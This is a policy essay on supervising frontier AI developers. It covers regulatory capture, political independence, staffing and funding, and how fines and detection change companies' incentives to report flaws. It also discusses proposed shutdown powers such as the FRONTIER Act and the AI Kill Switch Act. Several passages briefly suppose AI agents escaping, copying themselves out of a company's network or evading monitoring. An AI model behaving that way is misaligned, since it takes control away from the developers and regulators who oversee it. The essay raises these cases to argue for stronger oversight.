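A regulator could have every power discussed so far and still learn little, or do nothing with what it learns. Its staff may grow too close to the companies, its leaders may answer to politicians who don't want bad news, or its examiners may not understand what they find. Fixing one of these problems often makes another worse. For example, hiring examiners who understand frontier models can bring the staff closer to the companies, because most people with that knowledge have worked for a developer or could earn far more at one.

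### How companies win over their regulators

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator drifts towards serving the firms it oversees. Some of the most detailed evidence comes from GAO's *Large Bank Supervision* (2019), a review of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which oversees US national banks. The OCC had about 720 examiners for 20 of the largest banks, and some examiners worked inside the banks.

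The most obvious route to capture is through jobs, because an examiner who hopes a bank will offer them one has a reason not to annoy it. Between 2015 and 2017, 86 OCC employees told the agency that they were leaving for a bank or a similar institution. Of these, 59 had heard about the job through personal connections or because someone at the institution, in some cases the chief executive, had contacted them.

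Showing that an examiner went easy on a bank is harder. When examiners leave for a bank they recently examined, the OCC is supposed to have a colleague who examines a different bank check their work for undue favours. One of the 16 checks in those three years found a possible ethics violation. But the OCC skipped the check for three people who had worked on matters involving their new employer within the previous year, and a check of written work can't reveal questions the examiner chose not to ask. GAO's evidence shows that the OCC was at risk of capture, but it doesn't establish that banks had captured it.

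Companies also influence regulators through information. Officials depend on a firm's staff to explain its business, and *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that this makes it hard for officials not to defer to the firm. Frontier AI meets all three conditions that *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) says make capture more likely: rapid innovation, an industry that knows more than its regulator, and resources concentrated in a few firms.

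The third route is a shared outlook, which requires no bribe or job offer. Until 2013, the OCC's vision statement included the goal of helping national banks compete with other financial firms. The agency revised it after foreign reviewers questioned that goal. CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has a similarly mixed purpose. Mehta notes that the government steered it towards standards and innovation in 2025. In AI, a shared outlook may spread more through friendship than lobbying, because the safety staff of companies, evaluation groups and government institutes often know each other.

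A captured regulator may not notice that anything is wrong. GAO found that the OCC judged its own risk of capture by just two measures, the tone of its press coverage and whether examiners changed banks on schedule. Neither measure would show that an examiner was being lenient with a bank.

### What the remedies cost

Wills's longer paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, lists remedies that bank and nuclear regulators have tried. Most of them require expertise, which would be an AI regulator's scarcest resource.

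Under rotation, supervisors move to a different company at least every five years. The OCC does this with the heads of its large-bank teams, but its rotation policy covered only about 23% of its large-bank staff when GAO reviewed it. More junior team leaders could comply by taking a different job at the same bank. When supervisors move, the regulator loses what they knew about the company, including whom to ask and what managers had promised. An AI regulator could limit the loss by moving people one at a time, so that each team always included someone with a few years' experience of the company.

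A cooling-off period stops supervisors from joining a company they supervised until some time after they leave the regulator. For a year after leaving, senior OCC examiners can't take pay from a bank they were recently in charge of examining. Wills's list includes a period of several years. Of the remedies, this may hurt recruitment the most in AI, because a researcher who could earn $1 million a year at a developer may refuse a government job that stops them from going straight back. GAO warns that too many career restrictions shrink the pool of talent. A one-year ban that applied only to companies the person had supervised would deter fewer people, and the regulator could pay part of their salary during that year.

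Examining the same subject at several companies at once costs much less and builds expertise, since officials see how each developer handles the same problem. If one team reports no concerns about a practice that every other team has criticised, its managers will want to know why. But officials spend less time on problems peculiar to one company, and they may carry one developer's secrets to another.

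Overlapping agencies make capture harder because a company has to win over more than one of them. But they also split the few specialists among several employers, and each agency may assume that another is dealing with a problem. The US states, the federal government and the EU already overlap in overseeing AI, mostly by accident. They could share technical staff, or agree on which of them leads on each subject, while each keeps the right to ask its own questions.

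Outside review works slowly. The OCC disagreed with five of GAO's nine recommendations in 2019, but GAO later marked seven of the nine as implemented. One recommendation concerned drafts of key documents, which the OCC had required examiners to delete, so nobody could see later whether a manager had softened a finding. GAO wanted the agency to keep the drafts and record the internal debates behind important decisions. The OCC objected that keeping such records would leave time for fewer examinations. GAO replied that the Federal Reserve already recorded meetings where its staff debated findings, including any disagreements.

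The OCC had not adopted the other two recommendations when GAO last updated their status. One was to check for conflicts of interest when assigning staff to examinations, and the other was to track informal recommendations, which banks don't have to follow. GAO pointed out that some bankers may earn bonuses for avoiding formal findings, which gives them a reason to press for informal recommendations instead. Silicon Valley Bank failed despite receiving informal advice about interest rate risk. An AI regulator should track its informal recommendations from the beginning.

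Wills's list also includes hiring people with different views and appointing a devil's advocate. Both require few resources. In a team of 20, assigning one respected person to argue that the company is hiding something would take up 5% of the team's time.

### Who does the regulator answer to?

Independence from industry is of little use if the government of the day can bury a finding. The White House, for example, has asked CAISSI officials to report informally to one of its offices, according to an Associated Press story that ABC News carried in November 2026. The story relied on two former officials, who stayed anonymous to protect current staff. Critics feared that the White House might politicise the centre's decisions, or that someone might alter or tone down its findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence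 and money.

The White House did not answer the Associated Press's questions about the centre. It said in a statement that President Trump had set up the Super Intelligence Force and commissioned a report on AI risks from his science advisers, and that he would ensure continued American leadership.

In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs its science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration makes decisions on AI.

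Getting warnings to the White House faster is a reasonable aim, since a warning about a dangerous model is useless if it gets stuck in the Commerce Department. But the White House also wants American companies to lead the world in AI, and a bad test result could embarrass a company it has praised. Since the centre has stopped publishing its research, outsiders would struggle to tell whether anyone had changed a finding. The administration could get faster warnings without this risk by having the centre send each report to the White House, the Commerce Department and the relevant committees of Congress at the same time.

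#### What happened to the nuclear regulator

The NRC had far more formal independence than CAISI, but it has lost much of it. AI Now Institute's *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Independence* describes a series of executive orders in 2025. One let the White House budget office oversee the NRC's rule-making, and a later one required the NRC to decide on reactor licences faster. The orders also asked the NRC to consult the Defense and Energy departments about radiation exposure limits. AI Now, a research group critical of the technology industry, says both departments have incentives to speed up AI adoption and lack relevant experience with exposure limits.

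The administration argued that the NRC's caution had almost stopped the country from building reactors. That is a legitimate complaint, and an elected government is entitled to act on it. The president also changed the NRC's position through published orders, which Congress, the courts and groups like AI Now can read and challenge. In CAISI's case, the request to report to a White House office was informal, so nobody outside the government can read it.

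Thomas (2026) writes in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* that since the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the US president can remove the leaders of independent agencies at will. Any agency that oversees AI will therefore be under political control, and Thomas concludes that formal independence is no longer a reason to choose one agency over another. The British and European bodies aren't independent of politicians either. AISI is part of a government department, and the AI Office is part of the European Commission.

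Congress could still protect the regulator's independence by requiring it to publish its main findings by a fixed date, with secrets removed, and to record every contact from the White House about a particular company. GAO recommends a similar record of contacts with the regulated industry. State regulators help too, because a president can't dismiss them.

### Could a regulator be too independent?

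An official whom nobody can remove or overrule could also do a lot of damage. Wills warns that supervisors may use their powers so vigorously that they hold back useful innovation. Supervisors may be wrong about the science or dislike a company. If voters think a regulator is too strict or too lenient, they should be able to elect someone who will change its policy.

Elected politicians should set policy, including how much risk the country will accept and which companies the law covers. They shouldn't control how evidence is gathered or judged, such as which company examiners visit next or whether a particular model passed a test. This separation can weaken in practice, because politicians who can't change a result can still cut the budget of the team that produced it.

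Misuse is most worrying when a government can cite safety to act against a company it dislikes. An episode in 2026 shows how much power officials already have. Thomas writes that after Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced the company to disable it, and the White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. The government lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations. The officials may have had good safety reasons, but Thomas calls the approach ad hoc, and when officials negotiate in private, a company can't easily tell whether they want a safer model or a political favour.

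A proper regulator could make this kind of abuse harder because it would have to follow a procedure. The law could require officials to publish their criteria in advance, apply them to every developer, give written reasons, and allow appeals. It could also bar the government from using information gathered for safety in unrelated matters, such as contract negotiations or tax inquiries.

The danger of misuse is a good reason not to let one office collect secrets, judge them and punish companies without outside review. It is a weaker reason to have no regulator at all, since the government acted against two developers in 2026 without one.

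### Can officials understand what they find?

The available figures suggest that governments have far too few specialists:

| Body | Staff or money | What it has to cover |
|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | $10 million a year | Tests of models from at least five developers |
| UK AISI | About eight times CAISSI's budget, or roughly $80 million | Tests of frontier models, with no regulatory powers |
| EU AI Office | 140 staff before its enforcement powers took effect, 40 of them on AI safety | More than 30 companies that received its first requests for information |
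| California and Illinois | Emergency management agencies handle the filings alongside their other work | The large frontier developers |
| New York | A dedicated office whose costs the large developers pay | The large frontier developers |
| For comparison: the OCC in 2018 | About 720 examiners for large banks | 20 banks |

The OCC had 36 examiners for each large bank, while the EU AI Office had little more than one safety specialist for each company it questioned. This overstates the gap, because only a few of those companies build models that need close attention. But even if the office assigned all 40 specialists to five developers, each team would have eight people, less than half the size of the average New York Fed team for one of the largest banks.

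Pay is the main obstacle to hiring more. Thomas uses about $1 million a year as a benchmark for a high-quality AI engineer, while the ordinary pay scale for US civil servants stops at just under $200,000. At Thomas's benchmark, CAISI's whole budget would pay for ten engineers, with nothing left for computers. Twenty such engineers at each of five developers would cost $100 million a year, which is a lot for the Commerce Department but far less than the country spends on supervising banks.

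Not everyone needs to be that expensive, because experienced examiners can do the simpler checks. Wills adds that government can offer people a chance to serve the public and make important decisions. This probably attracts some excellent people for a few years, but fewer will stay if their work has no effect. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, want to make evaluation its own profession, with stable careers and scholarships for students who agree to work in it afterwards. Otherwise, they warn, people may work in it only until they get a job at a frontier company.

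Developers could also lend staff to the regulator. This is the fastest way for the regulator to get current knowledge, but also the most likely to spread the industry's outlook to it. Mehta would allow staff from AI companies to rotate through the groups that respond to threats, but would make them step aside when a report concerns their own employer. Borrowed staff could safely help build testing tools, but they shouldn't interpret the results.

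A competent regulator also needs stable leadership. In April 2026, CAISI's director lost the job within days of being hired. By July, the successor, Chris Fall, had also left (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). In November the centre still had no permanent director, and the head of its parent institute was doing both jobs.

### Should companies or taxpayers pay?

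GAO lists funding through fees from regulated firms among the factors that can increase the risk of capture. Such a regulator may hesitate to upset the companies that pay the fees, especially if they can leave. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide switched from the OCC to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which was also funded by fees and had a reputation for leniency. Congress abolished that office after the financial crisis.

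Funding a regulator through taxes avoids this problem but lets politicians quietly underfund it. CAISI's budget is an example, and even OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

Nguyen and colleagues propose that developers pay for shared testing tools, but that only money from outside the industry fund decisions about what "safe" means. Developers would also commit to several years of funding and model access in the same agreement, so that a company couldn't quietly withdraw either one.

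Thomas proposes a charge on companies that supply computing power, which would pass it on to their customers. The law would set a minimum and a maximum for the charge, each as a percentage of spending on computing. No single developer would have much influence over the regulator's income, which would grow with the industry.

A compulsory levy of this kind looks better than relying on taxes alone. The objection to companies paying their own auditors is weaker here, because a developer couldn't choose its regulator or refuse to pay after a critical report. But Congress would have to let the regulator spend the money without yearly approval, or politicians could still cut its budget. In return, the regulator should have to publish its accounts and undergo regular outside audits.

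### A new agency or an existing one?

A new agency could set its own pay, hire specifically for this work and start without ties to the industry. But it would take the longest to set up. Thomas thinks it could take years, and calls it the cleanest option but the hardest to get through Congress.

No existing American agency is fully suited to regulating AI developers. The SEC knows how to supervise an industry but can't test a model for biological or cyber threats. The Commerce Department already has CAISI's testers, but it traditionally promotes business. Thomas would separate CAISI's testing of frontier models from the institute that houses it and build a regulator inside the Commerce Department around that team. New York also built on an existing agency, putting its AI office in the department that regulates banks and insurers. That department has experienced examiners but not people who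 understand frontier models.

A third option became popular in Washington in July 2026. Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, called for a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under the SEC's supervision. Days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop.

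Both Thomas and *Adapting Financial Regulation’s Institutional Model for Frontier AI* argue that industry money would let such a body pay market wages, which is its main attraction. Thomas adds that the president couldn't dismiss its board. To guard against capture, independent members would outnumber industry members by two or three, close to FINRA's balance of 12 to 10. A new member would need majority support from both groups, so neither could fill the board with allies.

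Nguyen and colleagues are more cautious, because members who count as independent can still acquire conflicts of interest over time, and foreign governments may be reluctant to accept the judgment of a body that American companies pay for. The experts and the secrets would also both be in a private organisation, so a government that wants to learn about dangers early would face the same information gap with the oversight body that it had with the developers.

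A FINRA for AI would therefore need a duty to report serious findings to the government immediately, and a government supervisor with enough specialists of its own to question those findings. CAISI could become that supervisor, but it would need more than $10 million a year.

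## What gives a regulator's findings force?

A regulator's findings have force when a company loses more by hiding or ignoring a problem than by dealing with it. Consequences also affect what the regulator learns, because managers who expect none have less reason to report bad news. The fines in American AI laws are small compared with a large developer's revenue, and no American or British regulator has a clear legal power to stop a dangerous model.

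### When does it pay to report?

Suppose a company finds a flaw just before a launch. If it tells the regulator, it will have to delay the launch by a week. On purely financial grounds, it should report the flaw if:

*C* < *p* × (*F* + *S*)

*C* is the cost of reporting, in this case the revenue lost to the delay. *p* is the chance that the regulator would discover the flaw if the company hid it. *F* is the fine, and *S* is the company's other losses if the flaw is discovered, such as those from lawsuits and departing customers.

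California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* caps fines under SB 53 at $1 million per violation. New York's *Section 1427* (2026), which takes effect in January 2027, caps fines at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Article 101 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

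A company at California's threshold for "large" developers, $500 million in annual revenue, takes in about $9.6 million a week, and a hypothetical company with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in about $192 million. A late launch would cost either company less than a full week's revenue if its older products kept selling, so the table also shows a loss of a tenth of a week's revenue. Each entry is the chance of discovery above which the maximum fine alone makes reporting cheaper than hiding.

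| Maximum fine | $500 million a year, loses a tenth of a week | $500 million a year, loses a full week | $10 billion a year, loses a tenth of a week | $10 billion a year, loses a full week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, or first violation in New York: $1 million | 96% | Never cheaper | Never cheaper | Never cheaper |
| Later violation in New York: $3 million | 32% | Never cheaper | Never cheaper | Never cheaper |
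| EU: 3% of revenue | About 6% | About 64% | About 6% | About 64% |

"Never cheaper" means the company would save money by hiding the flaw even if it were certain to pay the fine. The European percentages barely change with company size because the fine and the lost revenue grow together.

These figures assume a single violation, the maximum fine and no other losses (*S* = 0). They also count lost revenue rather than profit and treat delayed sales as lost, which exaggerates the cost of reporting. But a company that loses its lead to a rival could lose revenue for much longer than a week.

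A regulator that is more likely to discover hidden flaws can deter companies from concealing them with smaller fines. If the larger company would lose $19.2 million by reporting, and the regulator discovers only 5% of hidden flaws, the fine has to exceed $384 million. If the regulator discovers half of them, the fine only has to exceed $38.4 million. Improving detection is usually a better investment than raising fines, because courts may hesitate to impose enormous fines, and because an inspector who finds a flaw early may prevent the harm as well as punish the concealment.

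California's lawmakers weakened SB 53's deterrent while the bill was going through the legislature. They cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to a bill analysis from the California State Assembly. Another analysis, from the California Legislature, shows that they also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, which would have made violations more likely to be discovered.

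SB 53 may still deter concealment, but mostly through *S*, the losses imposed by customers, investors or courts. If the larger company faced a 20% chance of discovery, reporting would be cheaper only if it expected discovery to cost more than $96 million in total, and the fine would account for only $1 million of that. Many managers also obey the law without doing this calculation, but a regulator can't rely on that when a launch is worth billions.

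### Why hiding a problem needs its own penalty

If a law punished only harm, a company could hide a near miss without penalty as long as no harm followed. Prosecutors would also have to prove that a model was dangerous, which experts may dispute for years. They could much more easily prove that a report was false by comparing it with the company's logs.

California and New York let their attorneys general seek fines for a missing document, a false or misleading statement, an unreported incident or a breach of the company's own safety framework. The fine depends on severity, but the maximum is the same for all four kinds of violation.

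Fines can discourage a company from reporting an incident. Suppose a company breaks its framework and an agent escapes as a result. If it reports the escape, it may have to pay $1 million for breaking the framework. If it stays silent and the state finds out, it may have to pay $2 million, because it has also failed to report an incident. Reporting is cheaper only if the chance of discovery is above 50%. If a safe harbour cut the fine for a company that reported promptly to $100,000, reporting would be cheaper whenever the chance of discovery was above 5%.

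Daily fines also help, because they give a company that has already hidden something a reason to confess. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a pending federal bill, would fine the largest developers up to $1 million for certain violations of its audit rules, including a material misstatement or omission in the report a developer files after an assessment. Each day of a violation would count separately, so hiding the truth for 100 days could cost $100 million.

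### From a question to an order to stop

A regulator whose only penalty is severe will rarely use it, so it also needs milder ones. Suppose examiners find that a developer's monitoring does not cover AI agents started by other agents, a flaw like one METR found at Anthropic. The table shows how the regulator's response could escalate, and which governments can take each step against an AI developer.

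| Response | In this example | Who has the power now |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Ask who knew about the gap, and since when | The EU; US attorneys general during an investigation |
| Required fix | Tell the company to monitor every agent within 14 days | The EU |
| Public finding | Describe the gap once the company has closed it | New York's office, through annual reports from 2028 |
| Fine | Charge the company if it misses the deadline | California; the EU; New York from January 2027 |
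| Personal liability | Prosecute an executive who certified that the monitoring was complete | Not part of the California, New York or EU penalties for frontier developers |
| Limit on deployment | Keep the model off the market until the company fixes the gap | The EU, for models on its market; China, for services to the public |
| Order to stop | Halt all use of the model, including inside the company | No clear power in any of these laws |

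The publicly known uses of these powers against frontier developers are the Commission's requests for information and the California attorney general's subpoena to OpenAI, which are among the least severe measures available.

Governments have used other laws to go further. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks, until it had added privacy notices and an age check. The export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 model are a more recent example. Officials determined to stop a model may find a law that lets them, but that law may not require them to show that the model is dangerous, and it may not give the company a quick appeal.

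#### Making executives answer for false statements

When a regulator fines a company, the shareholders bear the loss, while an executive who hid a problem may already have collected a bonus for launching the product. American company law deals with this by making the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company certify its accounts. They can go to prison for up to 20 years if they wilfully certify false ones.

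An AI law could similarly require a named executive to sign the quarterly summaries of risks from internal use. The offence should cover only statements the executive knew were false, since an honest forecast about a new model can easily be wrong. Having to sign would also give the executive a reason to ask the safety team what the summary left out.

#### The bills that would allow a shutdown

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary could limit the order to certain users or purposes, and it would normally extend to modified versions of the model and to new models trained largely on its outputs. A licensed auditor who found such a risk would have to alert the Secretary within 72 hours.

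Under the bill, a company that violated an order could be fined up to $10 million a day. A company with revenue of $10 billion a year takes in about $27 million a day, so it could pay the fine and still make money. The bill's other penalties therefore matter more. Courts could order the company to comply, and anyone who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

The bill would also stop states from enforcing their own rules on AI developers' risk disclosures, audits and incident reports, so the fines in California and New York would lose most of their purpose. State attorneys general could still opt in to help enforce the federal audit rules.

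The AI Kill Switch Act, a separate bipartisan bill introduced in July, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of an AI system that could cause catastrophic harm. According to Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), developers of the most powerful systems would have to maintain the technical ability to carry out such an order. That requirement is essential because a company's engineers can't fully shut down a model unless they can find every running copy. Even a perfect kill switch wouldn't work on stolen copies or on copies the developer had released for anyone to download.

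Neither bill is likely to become law before the current Congress ends in January. After the Hugging Face breach, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted a committee to take up the FRONTIER Act in September and add language on containing models, according to Kelley's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported in mid-September that consensus was elusive and that President Trump still opposed regulation.

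### What made companies comply in other industries

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research organisation RAND, compared seven sets of American security rules, including those for nuclear plants, chemical facilities, the electric grid and health records. It couldn't determine which approach produced the best security, because companies publish little about how secure they are, but it found several patterns in when companies followed the rules.

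Voluntary rules weren't enough to keep the electricity grid reliable. An industry body ran a voluntary scheme for years, but some companies didn't fully follow it. The body asked for legal powers, and Congress granted them in 2005, two years after the grid's largest blackout.

**Companies that certified themselves often fell short.** The Defense Department initially let contractors attest that they met its cybersecurity rules. Auditors checked a sample in 2019 and found that contractors weren't consistently following the rules, and some lacked basics such as multifactor authentication. Many contractors now need an outside assessment to win contracts. Health regulators found similar problems when they began auditing a sample of organisations that had assessed themselves.

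These cases support investing in detection. The health privacy rules allow fines and prison sentences, but they cover more than a million organisations, and at one point the government had only 60 investigators to enforce them.

The threat of losing a licence or authorisation can matter more to a company than a fine. A cloud company that breaks federal security rules can lose its authorisation to serve government agencies, and a nuclear operator can lose its licence. The threat works only if the company needs what it would lose. An AI developer with many private customers might give up federal contracts rather than accept strict oversight, but it couldn't operate without a mandatory licence.

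Publicity can also be a strong incentive. The health department keeps a public list, known as the "wall of shame", of data breaches affecting more than 500 people. Mitch and colleagues think some organisations fear exposure more than formal penalties, especially if they depend on customers' trust. This is a reason for regulators to publish confirmed findings about AI developers even when the fine would be trivial.

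Regulators in these industries rarely used their harshest penalties. They usually gave companies a plan and a timetable for fixing problems, and reserved punishment for serious, repeated or wilful violations. An AI regulator could do the same if companies believed it would eventually impose penalties.

Regulators can also lose their enforcement powers. The law behind the chemical security rules expired in 2023, so the agency responsible can no longer enforce them. An AI statute with an expiry date could lapse the same way while Congress was busy with other matters.

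### Could a contract give outsiders the power to stop work?

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, propose a way to start before a law passes. They argue that an outside evaluator who can only warn or publish doesn't control anything. Under their plan, a developer would sign a contract letting an independent supervisor halt a short, published list of actions:

- starting a training run above a set amount of computing power;
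- releasing a model above a set level of capability;
- letting autonomous agents operate outside a sandbox.

The supervisor would first take a concern to a named senior person at the company, then to the board, then to an independent body, with a deadline at each stage. Developers would pay for supervision through a shared fund, so no company could stop paying a supervisor it disliked. Investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers would support the contract by refusing to deal with any developer that had no such supervision.

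American banking offers a precedent. Before the country had a central bank, New York's clearing house, an association of banks, examined its members when rumours spread about them and could suspend or expel any that failed the examination. Expulsion was a serious threat because banks needed the clearing house to settle payments with each other.

AI developers don't depend on each other in the same way, so outside pressure would have to come from businesses that often want them to move faster. Rosenbacke and colleagues themselves say that the capital behind AI "bets on speed". Google runs its own data centres, and several large cloud providers have invested in the developers they serve. A provider that cut off a major developer would lose one of its best customers and might damage its own investment.

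The paper argues that a contract binds only the companies that sign it, and that it "binds least when it matters most". A developer facing a stop that could set its work back by years could withdraw, restructure itself or move the work to a country the contract doesn't reach. The paper concludes that contracts can bind willing developers, but that lasting oversight of the most powerful systems needs a law with licences, compulsory reports and sanctions.

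A contract would still be worth trying in the meantime, because it would show how often a supervisor wants to stop something and whether the company complies. The paper suggests that the stops on training and release take effect only once a set number of developers have signed, so that the first to sign wouldn't fall behind its rivals. It also discloses that three of its authors work on tools for the kind of decision review it recommends.

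### Would harsh penalties make companies less candid?

A company that fears a ruinous fine may tell its staff to write less down and have its lawyers approve every sentence of a report. A safe harbour for prompt reports would reduce that fear while leaving heavy fines in place for concealment.

Personal liability needs particular care. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that people who face too much of it will choose whatever is easiest to defend, like surgeons who protect their record by refusing the sickest patients. The researchers would judge people on how they made a decision, including whether they disclosed the evidence and answered warnings in writing, rather than on how it turned out. An executive who approved a launch after a proper review would then have a defence even if the model later caused harm.

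### Could officials stop a model on weak evidence?

They could, and sometimes they should. If an agent appears to be copying itself out of a company's network, officials can't wait weeks for proof. But a mistaken order could cost the company a great deal, so a stop based on weaker evidence should be shorter and narrower. The FRONTIER Act partly follows this principle:

| Step | Limit |
|---|---|
| Provisional order, based on a preliminary judgment | Lapses after 45 days at most |
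| Company's request for a hearing | Within 10 days of receiving the order |
| Decision after the hearing | Within 30 days of the request |
| Final order, based on a written finding | Lapses after 90 days unless the Secretary makes a new finding |
| Company's request to lift an order | Answer due within 14 days |

The Secretary would have to warn the company and let it fix the problem before issuing a provisional order, unless there was no time. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to share the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supported it. A second provisional order on the same subject would need materially different facts. The bill would also make this procedure the only way for the executive branch to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so officials couldn't use export controls for that purpose.

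Two parts of the bill need work. The first is its definition of an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk need only be "foreseeable and material", so the Secretary could arguably stop a model because a risk existed, without showing that any harm was near.

The second is the appeal, in which the Secretary, or an officer the Secretary chose, would run the hearing on the Secretary's own order. No court could review a provisional order before the final one, except on constitutional claims. A company with revenue of $10 billion a year takes in about $1.2 billion in 45 days, and it could lose much of that before an independent judge looked at the evidence.

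A better rule would let officials stop a specific activity for about a week on reasonable written grounds, and require a judge or an independent technical panel to approve anything longer. The order should stay in force during an appeal, as the bill provides for final orders, because otherwise a company could keep running a dangerous model by appealing. Under EU law, the European Commission must already hear a developer's reply before fining it, and the EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

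Officials can also do too little or act too late. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the Swiss financial regulator, which worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but not the strongest, before the bank collapsed in 2023. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors were also too slow. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore propose that supervisors record their decisions not to act, so that someone can review those too.

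### Would developers move abroad?

A developer can move its legal headquarters more easily than its researchers, data centres and customers. Moving also doesn't exempt a company from laws that apply to anyone selling in a market. The EU's AI Act covers American developers that offer models in Europe, and would still cover them if they moved from San Francisco to Singapore.

Threats to leave a market are often weaker than they sound. In May 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it couldn't comply with the AI Act, then said within days that the company had no plans to leave. Companies are more likely to withhold a product. In 2024 Meta said it would not release its next multimodal models in the EU because of regulatory uncertainty.

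Internal use is harder to regulate, because a company could train and run a model abroad without selling it to anyone. A law based on sales wouldn't cover that model, even if it were the company's most dangerous. A national law could instead cover any developer that does business in the country, wherever it trains its models, and require it to report on its foreign affiliates. Inspectors would still need the other country's permission to visit a data centre there.

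Strict rules could also help foreign competitors even if no developer moves abroad. Mitch and colleagues warn that strict security requirements could slow American developers while those in China face weaker ones. This is a good reason to apply the strongest powers to only a few developers and to set deadlines for officials' decisions. It is a weaker argument against penalties for false reports, because truthful reporting takes much less time than training a model.
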